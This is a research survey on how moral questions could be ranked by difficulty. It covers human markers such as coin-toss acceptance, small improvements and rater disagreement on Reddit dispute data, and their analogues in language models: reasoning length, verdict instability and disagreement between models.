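None of the differences was significant, and repeating the study with the last two questions swapped gave the same result. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, but most people in every group accepted the coin, contrary to Schaber's claim.

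The importance of the choice had a clearer effect. In another experiment, people named two countries they couldn't rank as places to live. When they imagined living there for a year, 75% accepted a coin toss, compared with 50% when they imagined staying for 25 years. One person who refused to choose a course by coin toss explained that you "can't leave a major decision to random chance". Chang could say that people who accept the coin are mistaken, since her claim is about what they should do. But researchers can't treat refusing a coin toss as a marker of parity if people refuse mainly because a lot is at stake.

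### What the test could add for moral questions

A close call and a case of parity may look alike on the other markers. For example, both could appear as weak net evidence in a drift-diffusion model, and a person facing either could report low confidence. But a small improvement to one option should settle only the close call. This prediction follows from the definitions. Messerli and Reuter's experiments don't test it, because they measured neither response time nor confidence and included no moral dilemmas.

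The prediction could be tested with the doctor who has to decide whether to tell an 80-year-old man about his cancer before his grandson's wedding. Suppose a nurse the man trusts could be with him when he hears the news, but only if the doctor tells him now. This would be a moral improvement to telling him now, which paying the doctor a dollar to do it would not be. A researcher would ask people to compare telling him now against waiting, then telling him now with the nurse present against waiting, and finally telling him now with the nurse against telling him now without her.

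| Type of case | Telling or waiting? | Telling with the nurse, or waiting? | Telling with or without the nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | neither is better | telling with the nurse | with |
| Parity, incomparability, vagueness or great uncertainty | neither is better | neither is better | with |
| Improvement makes no difference to the person | neither is better | neither is better | neither is better |

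The researcher would record response times and confidence on the first question to test whether these measures fail to distinguish the first two rows.

Some evidence from outside ethics suggests that indecision differs from indifference. In an experiment reported in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, most people actively randomised some of their choices. They took longer over these choices and were willing to pay to randomise, and to pay more when they felt more indecisive. Someone who is merely indifferent has no obvious reason to pay. But the experiment doesn't show that a close call and a case of parity take different amounts of time.

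A further complication with moral choices is that people may decline to choose even when they lean towards one side. In *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, knowing each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. One group could flip a coin instead of choosing, and the other had to pick a patient. Over 15 questions, the group with the coin option gave 581 answers for the more popular patient in each pair, 74 for the less popular one and 275 for the coin.

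If everyone who chose the coin had been indifferent, they would have split evenly between the two patients when forced to pick one. The more popular patients would then have received about 77% of the answers in the second group, but they received 83%. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the coin answers would have gone to the more popular patient if the coin had not been an option. McElfresh and colleagues cite research suggesting that people facing moral choices often don't want to "play god". A person who answers "neither" to the question about the doctor may likewise have a view but not want to be responsible for acting on it.

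Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, make a related distinction in a mathematical model of people whose priorities may conflict. A person asked whether a trolley should spare her mother or 1,000 strangers may be undecided because strong priorities conflict. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, she may be undecided because no priority gives her a reason either way. If she is forced to choose, her answer won't show that she was undecided in either case. In simulations, allowing people to report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when they didn't specify which state they were in. A small improvement might help distinguish the two states. Adding one more stranger to the 1,000 probably won't settle the first choice, but putting a ten-pound note in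 the plastic bag should settle the second.

### Differences too small to register

People can also be insensitive to a small improvement because their perception is coarse. Suppose someone draws two lines of similar length on opposite walls. You can't tell which is longer, and adding a millimetre to one of them doesn't help. But you can see the difference between the original line and the lengthened one if you put them side by side. You have made all three judgments in the small-improvement argument, even though one of the lines on the walls may well be longer. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, used judgments of line length to study "thick" indifference, which persists after small changes.

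Reuter and Messerli found signs of coarse judgment in another experiment with 151 people, who again named two drinks, events or courses. Some still couldn't rank the pair after a 5% discount on one option. When they then compared the discounted option with the same option at full price, only 6 of 21 preferred the discounted drink and only 3 of 14 the discounted event, while 17 of 29 preferred the discounted course. Yet when Reuter and Messerli asked a separate group only about the discount, 85% to 91% preferred the cheaper option.

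Their explanation uses Nien-hê Hsieh's idea that people compare things in "clumps". A teacher who gives only whole letter grades treats two B essays as equal, though pluses and minuses might separate them. Perhaps people who had just ignored a discount when comparing tea with coffee kept using the same coarse scale when comparing tea with tea. Reuter and Messerli suggest that fewer people did this with university courses because 5% of the fees could be hundreds of dollars or more.

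A researcher therefore shouldn't conclude that someone faces a hard case just because a small improvement to one option doesn't change their judgment. The researcher also needs to show that the person sees the change as an improvement, preferably by asking about it in a separate session.

### Running the argument backwards

People who make all three judgments may still not have to conclude that the careers are unequal. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that the argument uses transitivity to reject completeness, the principle that one option must be better or the two must be equal. You could just as well assume completeness and reject transitivity. If neither career is better, completeness implies that they are equal. The improved legal career is better than the original but not better than the other career, so transitivity fails. Regan instead keeps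 both principles and argues that a fully rational person wouldn't make all three judgments.

Messerli and Reuter claim that one version of the argument doesn't need transitivity, because if two careers are equal, you can replace one with the other in any comparison. Raleigh replies that this treats "equally good" as if it meant "identical". Assuming that one equally good career can replace the other in every comparison already implies the kind of transitivity in dispute.

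The traditional defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay for each swap and end up with her original option and less money. Critics reply that she could foresee this and refuse to trade. Raleigh leans weakly towards transitivity, but thinks the small-improvement argument does not support that choice.

This objection affects what the experiments can prove more than how to sort questions. People responded differently to a choice between law and art than to a choice between two law firms, and that difference needs an explanation whichever principle is false.

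### From undecided people to missing answers

Even if most people made all three judgments about the doctor, with plenty of time and all the relevant facts, there could still be a right answer. Chang's best reply to the objection that people just don't know how the options compare depends on choices where you are the authority, such as which dessert tastes better to you. The career experiments are similar, since Messerli and Reuter deliberately asked people about their own preferences, but nobody has the same authority over what a doctor owes a patient.

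Chang's second reply is that we can sometimes be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better and that they are not equal. She accepts that such certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, and in many moral dilemmas somebody's life is at stake.

How much we can learn from people's indecision also depends on what moral facts are. If the right answer depends on what people would value after reflection, as many of Theisen's participants seemed to think, then a lasting failure to rank the options is fairly direct evidence that neither answer is right. If moral facts are independent of what anyone values, the same failure may show only that people can't detect them. A confident ranking wouldn't prove that there is a fact either, since people can be confident where none exists.

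Researchers could test whether ignorance explains the difficulty by giving people more information about a case and more time to think about it. If ignorance is the cause, their uncertainty should shrink, and smaller improvements should be enough to settle the choice. If they still need an equally large improvement, ignorance becomes a less plausible explanation, while vagueness, incomparability and parity all remain possible.

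## Disagreement among raters: everyday disputes from Reddit

The last of the four markers is disagreement. One rich source of it is r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply that the poster is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, or nobody is, or that they need more information.

In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) built a data set for AI research from 32,766 of the forum's stories from late 2018 and early 2019, along with 626,714 verdicts from the comments. In one story, the poster had told an insurance salesperson "not interested" and closed the door before he could speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven readers who voted blamed the salesperson.

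In the sample that Lourie and colleagues used to describe the verdicts, 54% blamed the other person, 30% the story's author, 5% everyone and 9% nobody, and the rest asked for more information. These totals don't show how divided readers were about any particular story, since they could be the same if every story had produced a unanimous verdict. Measuring division requires looking at the votes on each story, and half of the stories had eight verdicts or fewer.

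### Few votes or real division

A ranking of stories based on eight votes each partly reflects chance. If a community is evenly divided over a story, eight voters from it will split four to four only 27% of the time, and 29% of the time the vote will be six to two or more lopsided. The average controversy score will be 0.36 instead of 0.50. If the community is divided 80 to 20, the vote will be unanimous 17% of the time and will split five to three or closer 20% of the time.

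Lourie and colleagues dealt with this by treating the verdicts on a story as a random sample of the community's views. They used all the stories to estimate how the share of the community holding each view usually varies from story to story, then combined that estimate with the votes on a particular story to get a range of plausible shares for it. (They modeled the shares with a Dirichlet distribution and the votes with a multinomial one.) For example, if there are only two verdicts and every share is equally likely beforehand, a vote of four to four gives a 95% interval of 21% to 79% for the share blaming the author, while a vote of 400 to 400 gives 47% to 53%. Both stories have a controversy score of 0.5, but only the second vote is good evidence that the community is divided.

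They also estimated how well a perfect forecaster could predict the most common verdict on each story. This forecaster knows exactly what share of the community holds each view, but not which members happened to vote. It would score only about 0.71, averaged over the five verdicts, where 1 is perfect. When a community is closely divided, the most common verdict in a small vote, such as one of eight people, may not match the community's most common view. Unlimited votes or unanimous communities would remove this error.

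The same reasoning applies to an AI model's predictions. A 50% probability for "the author is at fault" could reflect uncertainty about which verdict all the readers will agree on, or a confident prediction that half of them will blame the author. Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer of their models so that the output could distinguish these two cases.

The method assumes that people vote independently and that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdicts. Both assumptions are doubtful on Reddit, because readers can look at other comments before they vote, although these appear below the reply box, and a divisive story may attract more comments than a dull one. Even if both assumptions held, the method would estimate how a community divides, which is different from how unsure its members are.

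### Two groups with the same split

In the wavering group described earlier, everyone has a 50% chance of giving either verdict. The divided group was less realistic, because its members never changed their answers. Suppose instead that half of them blame the author with probability 0.88 and the other half with probability 0.12. (On the Rasch model, each of them is two points away from being evenly balanced.)

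| | Everyone at 0.5 | Half at 0.88, half at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share blaming the author | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two different people agree | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that one person gives the same verdict twice | 50% | 79% |
| Expected switches among 100 people asked twice | 50 | 21 |

The 79% is the chance of giving the likely verdict twice plus the chance of giving the unlikely one twice, or 0.88² + 0.12². Two different people in the divided group agree 79% of the time if they are on the same side and 21% of the time if they are on opposite sides, for an average of 50%. Agreement between raters therefore can't distinguish the groups, however many people vote.

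A small number of repeated judgments would distinguish the two groups much better. If a researcher asked 40 people in each group twice, about 20 would switch in the wavering group and about 8 in the divided one, and chance would rarely hide a difference that large. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) describes a similar test outside ethics, in which people judged ambiguous pictures again after five months. Their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.79, compared with about 0.67 between different people. Only some of the disagreement therefore came from lasting differences between people.

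Raters can also switch labels without being in doubt. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then did it again months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently, and the changes followed a pattern. Similarly, a Reddit reader who thinks that both people behaved badly might vote "everyone" one month and "the author" the next, without changing her view of what either did.

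Confidence ratings are a cheaper substitute for asking twice. They have the weaknesses described earlier, but they at least come from the individual.

Researchers can also check whether the same people side together on many questions. Lourie and colleagues had 1,000 people answer the same 20 questions about which of two actions was less ethical. One pair in their data set compares asking a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library with putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. If a few broad traits, such as a concern for fairness, divided people into camps, people's answers to different questions would tend to be correlated. But a model with a few such traits explained little of the variation. This is evidence against broad camps, though people could still have firm opinions on individual questions. Lourie and colleagues suspect that pairing actions at random made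 the questions odd, because often neither action was clearly worse.

### How sure each side sounds

In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured how certain the forum's commenters were as well as how divided. They selected 135 disputes with at least 50 verdicts each and 54,827 in total, an average of about 400 per dispute, which is enough to make sampling error small. They sorted the verdicts into two groups, at fault or not at fault, according to how each judged the poster, and used a language model to rate how certain each comment sounded. The model's ratings agreed well with those of experts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is full agreement).

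When the minority was smaller than about 30%, the majority usually sounded more certain. Near an even split, either side could sound more certain. In an example from Chen and colleagues, 48% of commenters blame the author and 88% of them are certain, while 52% don't and 65% of those are certain. A controversy score of 0.48 would not capture this difference, or the fact that about three quarters of all the commenters are certain, which looks more like the divided group than the wavering one.

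A comment that sounds certain is only rough evidence that its writer feels certain. Some people always write that way, and readers who can't decide may not comment at all. Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 2,159 paid participants, who rated their own confidence on a four-point scale. Each participant judged two of the disputes, and participants chose the highest rating, "certain", for 2,394 of the 4,318 first judgments (55%).

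This is more confidence than one would expect if people disagreed because they were unsure, since 105 of the 135 disputes were closely divided on Reddit, with minorities of 30% or more. Even if participants had been certain about every one of the other 30 disputes, about 43% of their judgments on the closely divided ones would still have been certain. Many people evidently don't find these disputes hard, even though the community disagrees about them.

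### Learning that others disagree

After judging a dispute, participants in the experiment saw how many Reddit users agreed with them, how certain each side sounded, both, or neither. They then judged it again. Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the person changed their verdict or lost confidence, and as strengthened if they kept their verdict and became more confident.

| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened, if not already certain |
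|---|---|---|
| None about other people | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty of each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Controversy | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Seeing only the controversy tripled the rate at which participants' judgments weakened, although they learned no new facts and read no arguments. In this group, 27.3% of judgments weakened when most Reddit users disagreed with the participant, compared with 7.9% when most agreed.

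The people who saw nothing about others in effect judged the same dispute twice, and very few of them changed their minds. If they had been wavering, half should have switched. But the two judgments were only minutes apart, so people could easily have repeated an answer they remembered.

Being in the minority is evidence of error only under certain conditions, so people who weakened their verdicts had not necessarily noticed a mistake. Suppose that a dispute has a right answer, either verdict is equally likely to be right beforehand, and 100 people judge independently, each with a 55% chance of being right. If they split 60 to 40, the probability that the majority is right is about 98%. Now suppose that 95 of them copied earlier comments and only five judged independently, three siding with the majority and two with the minority. The probability that the majority is right falls to 55%. If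 the dispute has no right answer, being in the minority can't be evidence of error.

The experiment didn't test any of these conditions. Chen and colleagues say their results show that people revised their judgments, not that the revisions were improvements. People who weakened their judgments may have reasoned that so many others were unlikely to be wrong, or they may just have disliked standing alone. When participants saw both how controversial a case was and how certain each side was, they tended to weaken their judgments less if their own side was more certain, but the other side's certainty had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority hold on to a good judgment or protect a bad one from correction.

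Researchers who want to rank disputes would do better to collect verdicts before the raters see one another's. People in the minority were more likely to waver, so visible verdicts probably make a community look more united than it would if everyone judged alone. Chen and colleagues counted verdicts in comments and ignored Reddit's vote totals, partly because users tend to back the leading verdict, but the commenters could also see each other's verdicts.

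### Agreeing on who benefits but not on what to do

People might disagree about a dispute because they understand the story differently. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, collected evidence on this while preparing a test of AI models. They adapted 100 dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral problems. In one, a teacher sees a colleague who is a close friend bullying students, and has to decide whether to report it. Three annotators said which option was better for the person described, here the friend. They also said which option to choose, once from the dilemma alone and again after reading a negative consequence of each option.

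The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One pair of annotators agreed on what to do in 65% of the dilemmas. With two options, they would agree on about 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.30. Across all three annotators, kappa for what to do was 0.32 before they read the consequences and 0.36 afterwards, while kappa for who benefits was 0.92. The pairwise figures imply that all three agreed on who benefits in 94 dilemmas, but on what to do in only 49 before reading the consequences and 52 afterwards.

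This suggests that the disagreement was mainly evaluative. The annotators understood the stories well enough to agree on whose interests each option served. If they had disagreed because they imagined different consequences, reading the same consequences should have brought them much closer together. In the bullying case, everyone can see that silence is better for the friend, and the remaining question is how much the friend's interests should count against those of the students.

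This conclusion rests on only three annotators, and one unusual annotator could lower agreement a lot. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people judge whether a sentence follows from a text or picture, includes a similar check, which removes one person's judgments from each item and recalculates the results. For the dilemmas, leaving out any one annotator leaves a pair whose kappa on what to do is between 0.30 and 0.38, so no single annotator is responsible for the low agreement. The gap between 0.92 and these figures is also far too large to come from which 100 dilemmas were chosen, though the rise from 0.32 to 0.36 could easily be chance.

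Carelessness doesn't explain the gap either. If every question had a right answer and the annotators made independent mistakes, they would have to be wrong about who benefits 2% of the time and about what to do 22% of the time to produce the observed agreement. The same people reading the same stories are unlikely to be that much more careless about one question, though they could make more mistakes on it because it is harder. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the moral part of the task, but the figures don't show whether the annotators had different values or were struggling to find an answer.

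Three annotators are too few to measure degrees of controversy. With two options and three votes, an item's controversy score is either 0 or 0.33, so the scores split the dilemmas into two groups but can't rank them within each group. A 2–1 vote could come from a population that divides evenly or from one in which 90% of people agree, where 27% of three-person samples would split that way.

Low kappas also occur on questions that aren't moral. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports values of 0.31 to 0.41 between pairs of annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The values were low partly because annotators used the labels differently, with one choosing "neutral" more often than the others and another choosing "contradiction" more often. A kappa of 0.3 alone would therefore have shown very little about the dilemmas, and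 the evidence for evaluative disagreement in them is the contrast between the questions.

### Mistakes and legitimate differences

Researchers who work on language data use the term "human label variation" for cases where people give the same item different but plausible labels (*EVADE*, 2025). *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) contrasts this with annotation error, where someone chooses a label for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or software faults. Better training and clearer instructions can reduce errors, but they shouldn't remove legitimate differences. The paper cites an analysis of two data sets in which people compared AI answers. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to error.

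Telling slips from legitimate disagreement usually requires more than a list of labels. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, producing 1,933 labels with explanations. The same four then judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. If an annotator rejects a label she gave earlier, it was probably a slip. If others accept the explanation for a label they didn't choose, the label is probably a legitimate alternative.

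The same procedure could work for disputes on Reddit. In a hypothetical post, a woman leaves her brother's wedding early because her child is ill. One reader blames her because "she didn't tell anyone", but the post says she told her brother. Another blames her because her husband could have taken the child home. The first reader has made a checkable mistake and would probably withdraw the verdict after rereading the post. The second has given a reason that even people who reject the verdict can recognise as relevant.

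Moral reasons are harder to sort in other cases. Someone might write that wedding guests owe the couple nothing, and a judge might reject this as a bad reason because she thinks they owe the couple something. This would be another moral disagreement, and counting her rejection as proof of an error would favour whichever view is more common among the judges. When people reject their own earlier reasons, that is safer evidence of an error, though they can also reject a good reason after changing their minds.

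*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that divides the variation in labels among several sources, including the difficulty of the item, the leanings of each annotator and noise from one occasion to the next. The model can assume either one truth that everyone is trying to report or a truth that differs between people, and it includes a test of which assumption fits a task better. Disagreement in the wavering group would show up as noise between occasions, and in the divided group mostly as differences between people. But a good fit for individual truths would show only that people differ consistently, which could also happen if half of them were consistently wrong.

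Some errors in the Reddit data come from the software that Lourie and colleagues used to extract verdicts from comments, rather than from the voters. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 9% of the verdicts recorded against the story's author had been misclassified. These errors matter most for stories on which everyone agrees, because a few of them make a unanimous community look slightly divided.

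### Who votes, and on what

The forum had about 2.8 million visitors a week in August 2026 but only about 130,000 contributions, so most visitors cast no vote. Those who do vote are self-selected English speakers who enjoy judging strangers. They hear only the author's side of the story, and the author may leave out the worst of her own behaviour, which may be one reason the most common verdict blames somebody else. A story can therefore look easy to judge because its author described it unfairly.

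A different mix of raters can also reverse which of two disputes ranks as harder, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 90% of younger readers and 10% of older ones side with a son who refuses to lend his parents money, while 70% of both groups side with a woman who reads her sister's diary. If half the raters are young, the controversy scores are 0.50 for the loan and 0.30 for the diary. If 90% of them are young, the loan's score falls to 0.18, while the diary's stays at 0.30.

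Measured disagreement also depends on the choice of labels. If half the readers say that the author alone is at fault and half say that everyone is, the vote is evenly split under the forum's own categories. Chen and colleagues count both verdicts as blaming the author, so they give the same story a controversy score of 0.

How they selected disputes also affects what the scores mean. They wanted many closely divided cases, so they chose 105 disputes with minorities of 30% or more and only 30 with smaller ones. A dispute with a 30% minority is therefore among the least divided quarter of their collection, but might be among the most divided in a random sample of the forum. The weakening rate of 15.9% would probably be lower for a typical dispute, because fewer people would be in a large minority, or in the minority at all. They also left out distressing topics such as death, race and sex,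 where many of the hardest moral questions arise.

Kappa depends on the selection of cases in the same way. If Shafiei and colleagues had added 100 cases as clear as pushing a stranger off a bridge for a photograph, with the right answer listed first in half of them, average agreement on what to do would have risen from 66% to 83%. Kappa would have roughly doubled, to 0.66, even if the annotators' judgments of the original 100 dilemmas had stayed the same.

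## Markers taken from language models: reasoning length, instability and disagreement

Markers of difficulty are slow to collect from people. To find out whether people are wavering, a researcher has to ask them the same question twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answer. A language model can answer a thousand dilemmas in an afternoon, and it normally starts each conversation with no record of the last one. If its behaviour tracked what people find hard, researchers could rank moral questions by difficulty without recruiting participants.

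The human markers have rough counterparts in models. The amount of text a model writes before it answers is a bit like response time. A verdict that changes when a researcher repeats the question resembles wavering, and disagreement between several models resembles controversy.

### Reasoning length and human decision time

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a trace or chain of thought, before answering. Researchers measure its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that this length predicted how long people spent on arithmetic, logic and other problems with correct answers.

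Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, used a task without correct answers. He showed each of 1,854 American adults 15 pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The posts varied at random in the slur they contained (if any), their topic, the apparent race and gender of the writer, the number of likes and a few other features. Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs.

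This design sets the difficulty in advance, so it avoids the circularity of calling a question hard because people answered it slowly. When only one of two posts contains a racist slur, a reader can decide on that basis, but when both contain the same slur, the reader has to look for some other difference.

| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of slur in both posts (or none in either), against different types | 31% longer | 51% to 306% more tokens |
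| No slur in either post, against a racist slur in one and none in the other | 69% longer | 109% to 1,009% more tokens |

The human figures are adjusted for each person's usual pace and for people speeding up as they went. The posts were all similar in length, so reading time can't explain much of the difference.

For single decisions, the correlation between the time people took and the number of tokens a model used was only 0.15 to 0.19, depending on the model. When Davidson averaged the decisions within each of the 28 possible combinations of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging within random groups of the same size gave correlations no higher than those for single decisions, so averaging alone did not cause the rise.

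The high figure means that token counts can rank 28 *kinds* of comparison. A difficulty scale has to rank individual questions, and the low figure is a poor guide to how well token counts would do that, because one person's time on one pair is very noisy. Even a prediction based on the average effect of every feature in the posts would correlate with that time at only about 0.26. Measuring how well token counts rank particular pairs would require many people to judge each pair, and here only one person did.

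The task is also arguably only partly moral, since participants applied a policy somebody else had written, although they had to judge how serious each violation was. They were slowest when neither post contained a slur or when both were fairly mild. Choosing the worse of two nearly harmless posts is a close comparison but not much of a moral dilemma. Neither a long trace nor a long pause therefore seems to distinguish conflict from near-indifference.

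The text of a trace might resolve some of this ambiguity. Davidson and two assistants read 200 summaries of one model's reasoning. The summaries mentioned the posts' topics in 95% of cases where the slurs were the same and 78% where they differed. They also mentioned likes and replies more often when the slurs were the same. A researcher could similarly check whether a trace about a moral dilemma lists serious considerations on both sides. But a model can give reasons that had little to do with its answer, so the list would be weak evidence at best.

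### Long traces that end in the wrong answer

People and models may take longer on the same problems but still behave differently when they struggle. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from three non-moral tasks: visual puzzles on a grid, short stories that call for physical and social inferences, and yes-or-no questions about relations between things.

On the grid puzzles, models tended to write longer reasoning traces for puzzles that took people more time, though the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30). Wang also compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models' failed attempts produced traces about 26% longer than their successful ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the 26% figure compares models that solved a puzzle with models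 that didn't.

The pattern was similar on the short stories, although the human difference there could have been due to chance. It was less clear on the questions about relations, where successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, and a contrast between the two appeared only in a joint analysis. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so it provides little evidence either way.

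Some people apparently give up on the grid puzzles. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. So a person may answer quickly because a puzzle seems easy or because it seems hopeless. The same could happen with a moral question if a person sees no way to weigh a friend's interests against a stranger's and just picks an answer.

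A model's long reasoning trace may reflect trouble that people wouldn't have. Suppose a dilemma depends on who is related to whom in a large family, and people follow this easily but a model keeps confusing two cousins. The trace will be long, and the dilemma will rank as hard for a reason that has nothing to do with ethics. A researcher could spot this kind of confusion in a puzzle by checking the model's answer, but a moral dilemma usually has no agreed answer to check against.

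### Does the effort setting matter?

Some models have a setting for how much reasoning they should do. If the ranking of questions by token count changed with the setting, token counts would be a poor basis for a scale of difficulty. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026; a different Wang) ran two models at low, medium and high effort on six tasks, again none of them moral, covering arithmetic, logic, relational reasoning and intuitive judgments about causes.

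Within tasks, the match with human times was almost the same at every effort setting. The average correlation, on a transformed scale that makes correlations easier to average, was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. Hu and Wang suggest that training determines how a model distributes its reasoning across problems, and that the setting only limits the total.

However, the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, high effort produced about as many tokens as low effort, so the experiment was a weak test of whether more reasoning would change the match. The statistical evidence was also inconclusive, because the data were only about 2.4 times more probable if the setting had no effect than if it had one.

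Differences between models are much larger. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on moral scenarios with a light reasoning mode switched on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639, 80 times as many. Qwen3.5 would account for 63% of a simple average of the five models' token counts. When combining models, it is therefore better to rank the questions within each model first and then average the ranks.

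### Asking a model the same question again

The most direct evidence on instability comes from a 2026 experiment with 2,939 disputes from r/AmItheAsshole. The researchers gave them to four models from 2024 and early 2025, first as written and then with changes, and collected 129,156 judgments. The disputes, unlike the puzzles, are moral questions of the kind a difficulty scale would have to rank.

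| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same text again) | 8.3% |
| Surface details, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive additions, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint, such as telling the story in the third person | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain its verdict before giving it | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate field for standing instructions | 22.5% |

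Surface edits changed no more verdicts than repeating the question did, so they add nothing to a measure of difficulty. Similarly, Madur found that every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios.

A change of viewpoint had a much larger effect, but it may not have kept the underlying conflict quite the same, as intended. In one rewritten story, "my ex" became "their partner", which changes the relationship. A reader may also reasonably judge a confession differently from an outsider's report, because the way people describe their own conduct is some evidence about them. Moving the instructions adds no moral information, yet it still changed more than a fifth of verdicts. A researcher who ranked disputes by how often one model's verdict flipped would partly be ranking them by their sensitivity to prompt layout.

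The researchers also tested whether inconsistency predicts flips. They asked the same question 15 times, measured how mixed the last 14 verdicts were, and counted a flip whenever the verdict on an edited story differed from the first of the 15. The correlation between inconsistency and flips ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across the four models, and the estimated flip rate was roughly twice as high for disputes with less consistent verdicts as for those with more consistent ones.

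Some of this link would exist even if every edit were irrelevant, because inconsistent verdicts often differ from one run to the next. Suppose 60% of a model's verdicts on a dispute are against the author, whatever the wording. Two verdicts will then differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, so an edit with no effect will seem to flip nearly half of them. If 95% of the verdicts are against the author, the figure is 9.5%. Asking the original question many times, without edits, would be a simpler way to build a difficulty scale.

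### What a changing verdict means

When a person changes her answer without remembering the first one, she was probably in doubt. This inference is weaker for a language model, because models learn from text by many people. If half of a community firmly blames the author of a story and half firmly doesn't, a model trained on their comments might give each verdict about half the time. Its answers would vary like those of an unsure person, even though the people it learned from were sure and disagreed with each other. Repeating the question, which distinguishes doubt from disagreement in a group of people, may therefore not do so with a model.

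The amount of variation also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model produces its less likely outputs. If a model choosing between two one-word verdicts gives one with probability 0.6 at a temperature of 1, that probability rises to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.69, at a temperature of 0.5. At zero, the model should give the same verdict every time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes dilemmas look easier even though the dilemmas are the same. It doesn't change how two-answer dilemmas rank by apparent difficulty, as long as the temperature stays above zero and the researcher asks often enough to measure the differences.

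In the Reddit experiment, verdicts that blamed the other person were the most stable, and verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody were the least stable. The disputes that received the less stable verdicts may have been harder. But the labels also overlap, so a model, like a human voter, could switch between them without assessing the dispute differently.

Four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied the format of the question. In nearly half of the readable reasoning traces, the model rechecked its assumptions or considered a counterargument, and the models tended to do this on the same disputes. They agreed on the verdict 24.6% of the time on disputes with a lot of rechecking and 81.7% of the time on disputes with little. Something about the heavily rechecked disputes evidently affects several models in the same way. It could be a conflict of values,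 but a missing fact or a confusing story would probably have a similar effect.

### Twenty-one disputed scenarios

To look more closely at disagreement between models, Madur wrote 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, cases of disloyalty and harmless taboo-breaking, and contemporary policy questions. Five models judged each scenario three times with reasoning off (or at its minimum) and then three times with it on, and he took the majority verdict.

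All five models agreed on 79 scenarios with reasoning off. Over the whole set, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. Reasoning rarely changed a model's verdict, from 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to 9% for Qwen3.5. This resembles the finding that encouraging people to deliberate barely changes their answers to sacrificial dilemmas.

On the other 21 scenarios, alpha was 0.08 without reasoning, which is close to chance, and 0.23 with it. The 95% interval for the increase runs from −0.05 to 0.36, so reasoning may have made no difference. The average number of model pairs that agreed on a scenario, out of ten, rose from 5.4 without reasoning to 6.7 with it (p = 0.026). Madur notes that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons he made.

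The way he chose the 21 scenarios also favours a rise in agreement. He picked them because at least one model had disagreed with the rest when reasoning was off. Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree if the models split four to one and four agree if they split three to two. The average number of agreeing pairs therefore had to lie between 4 and 6 without reasoning, but could go as high as 10 with it.

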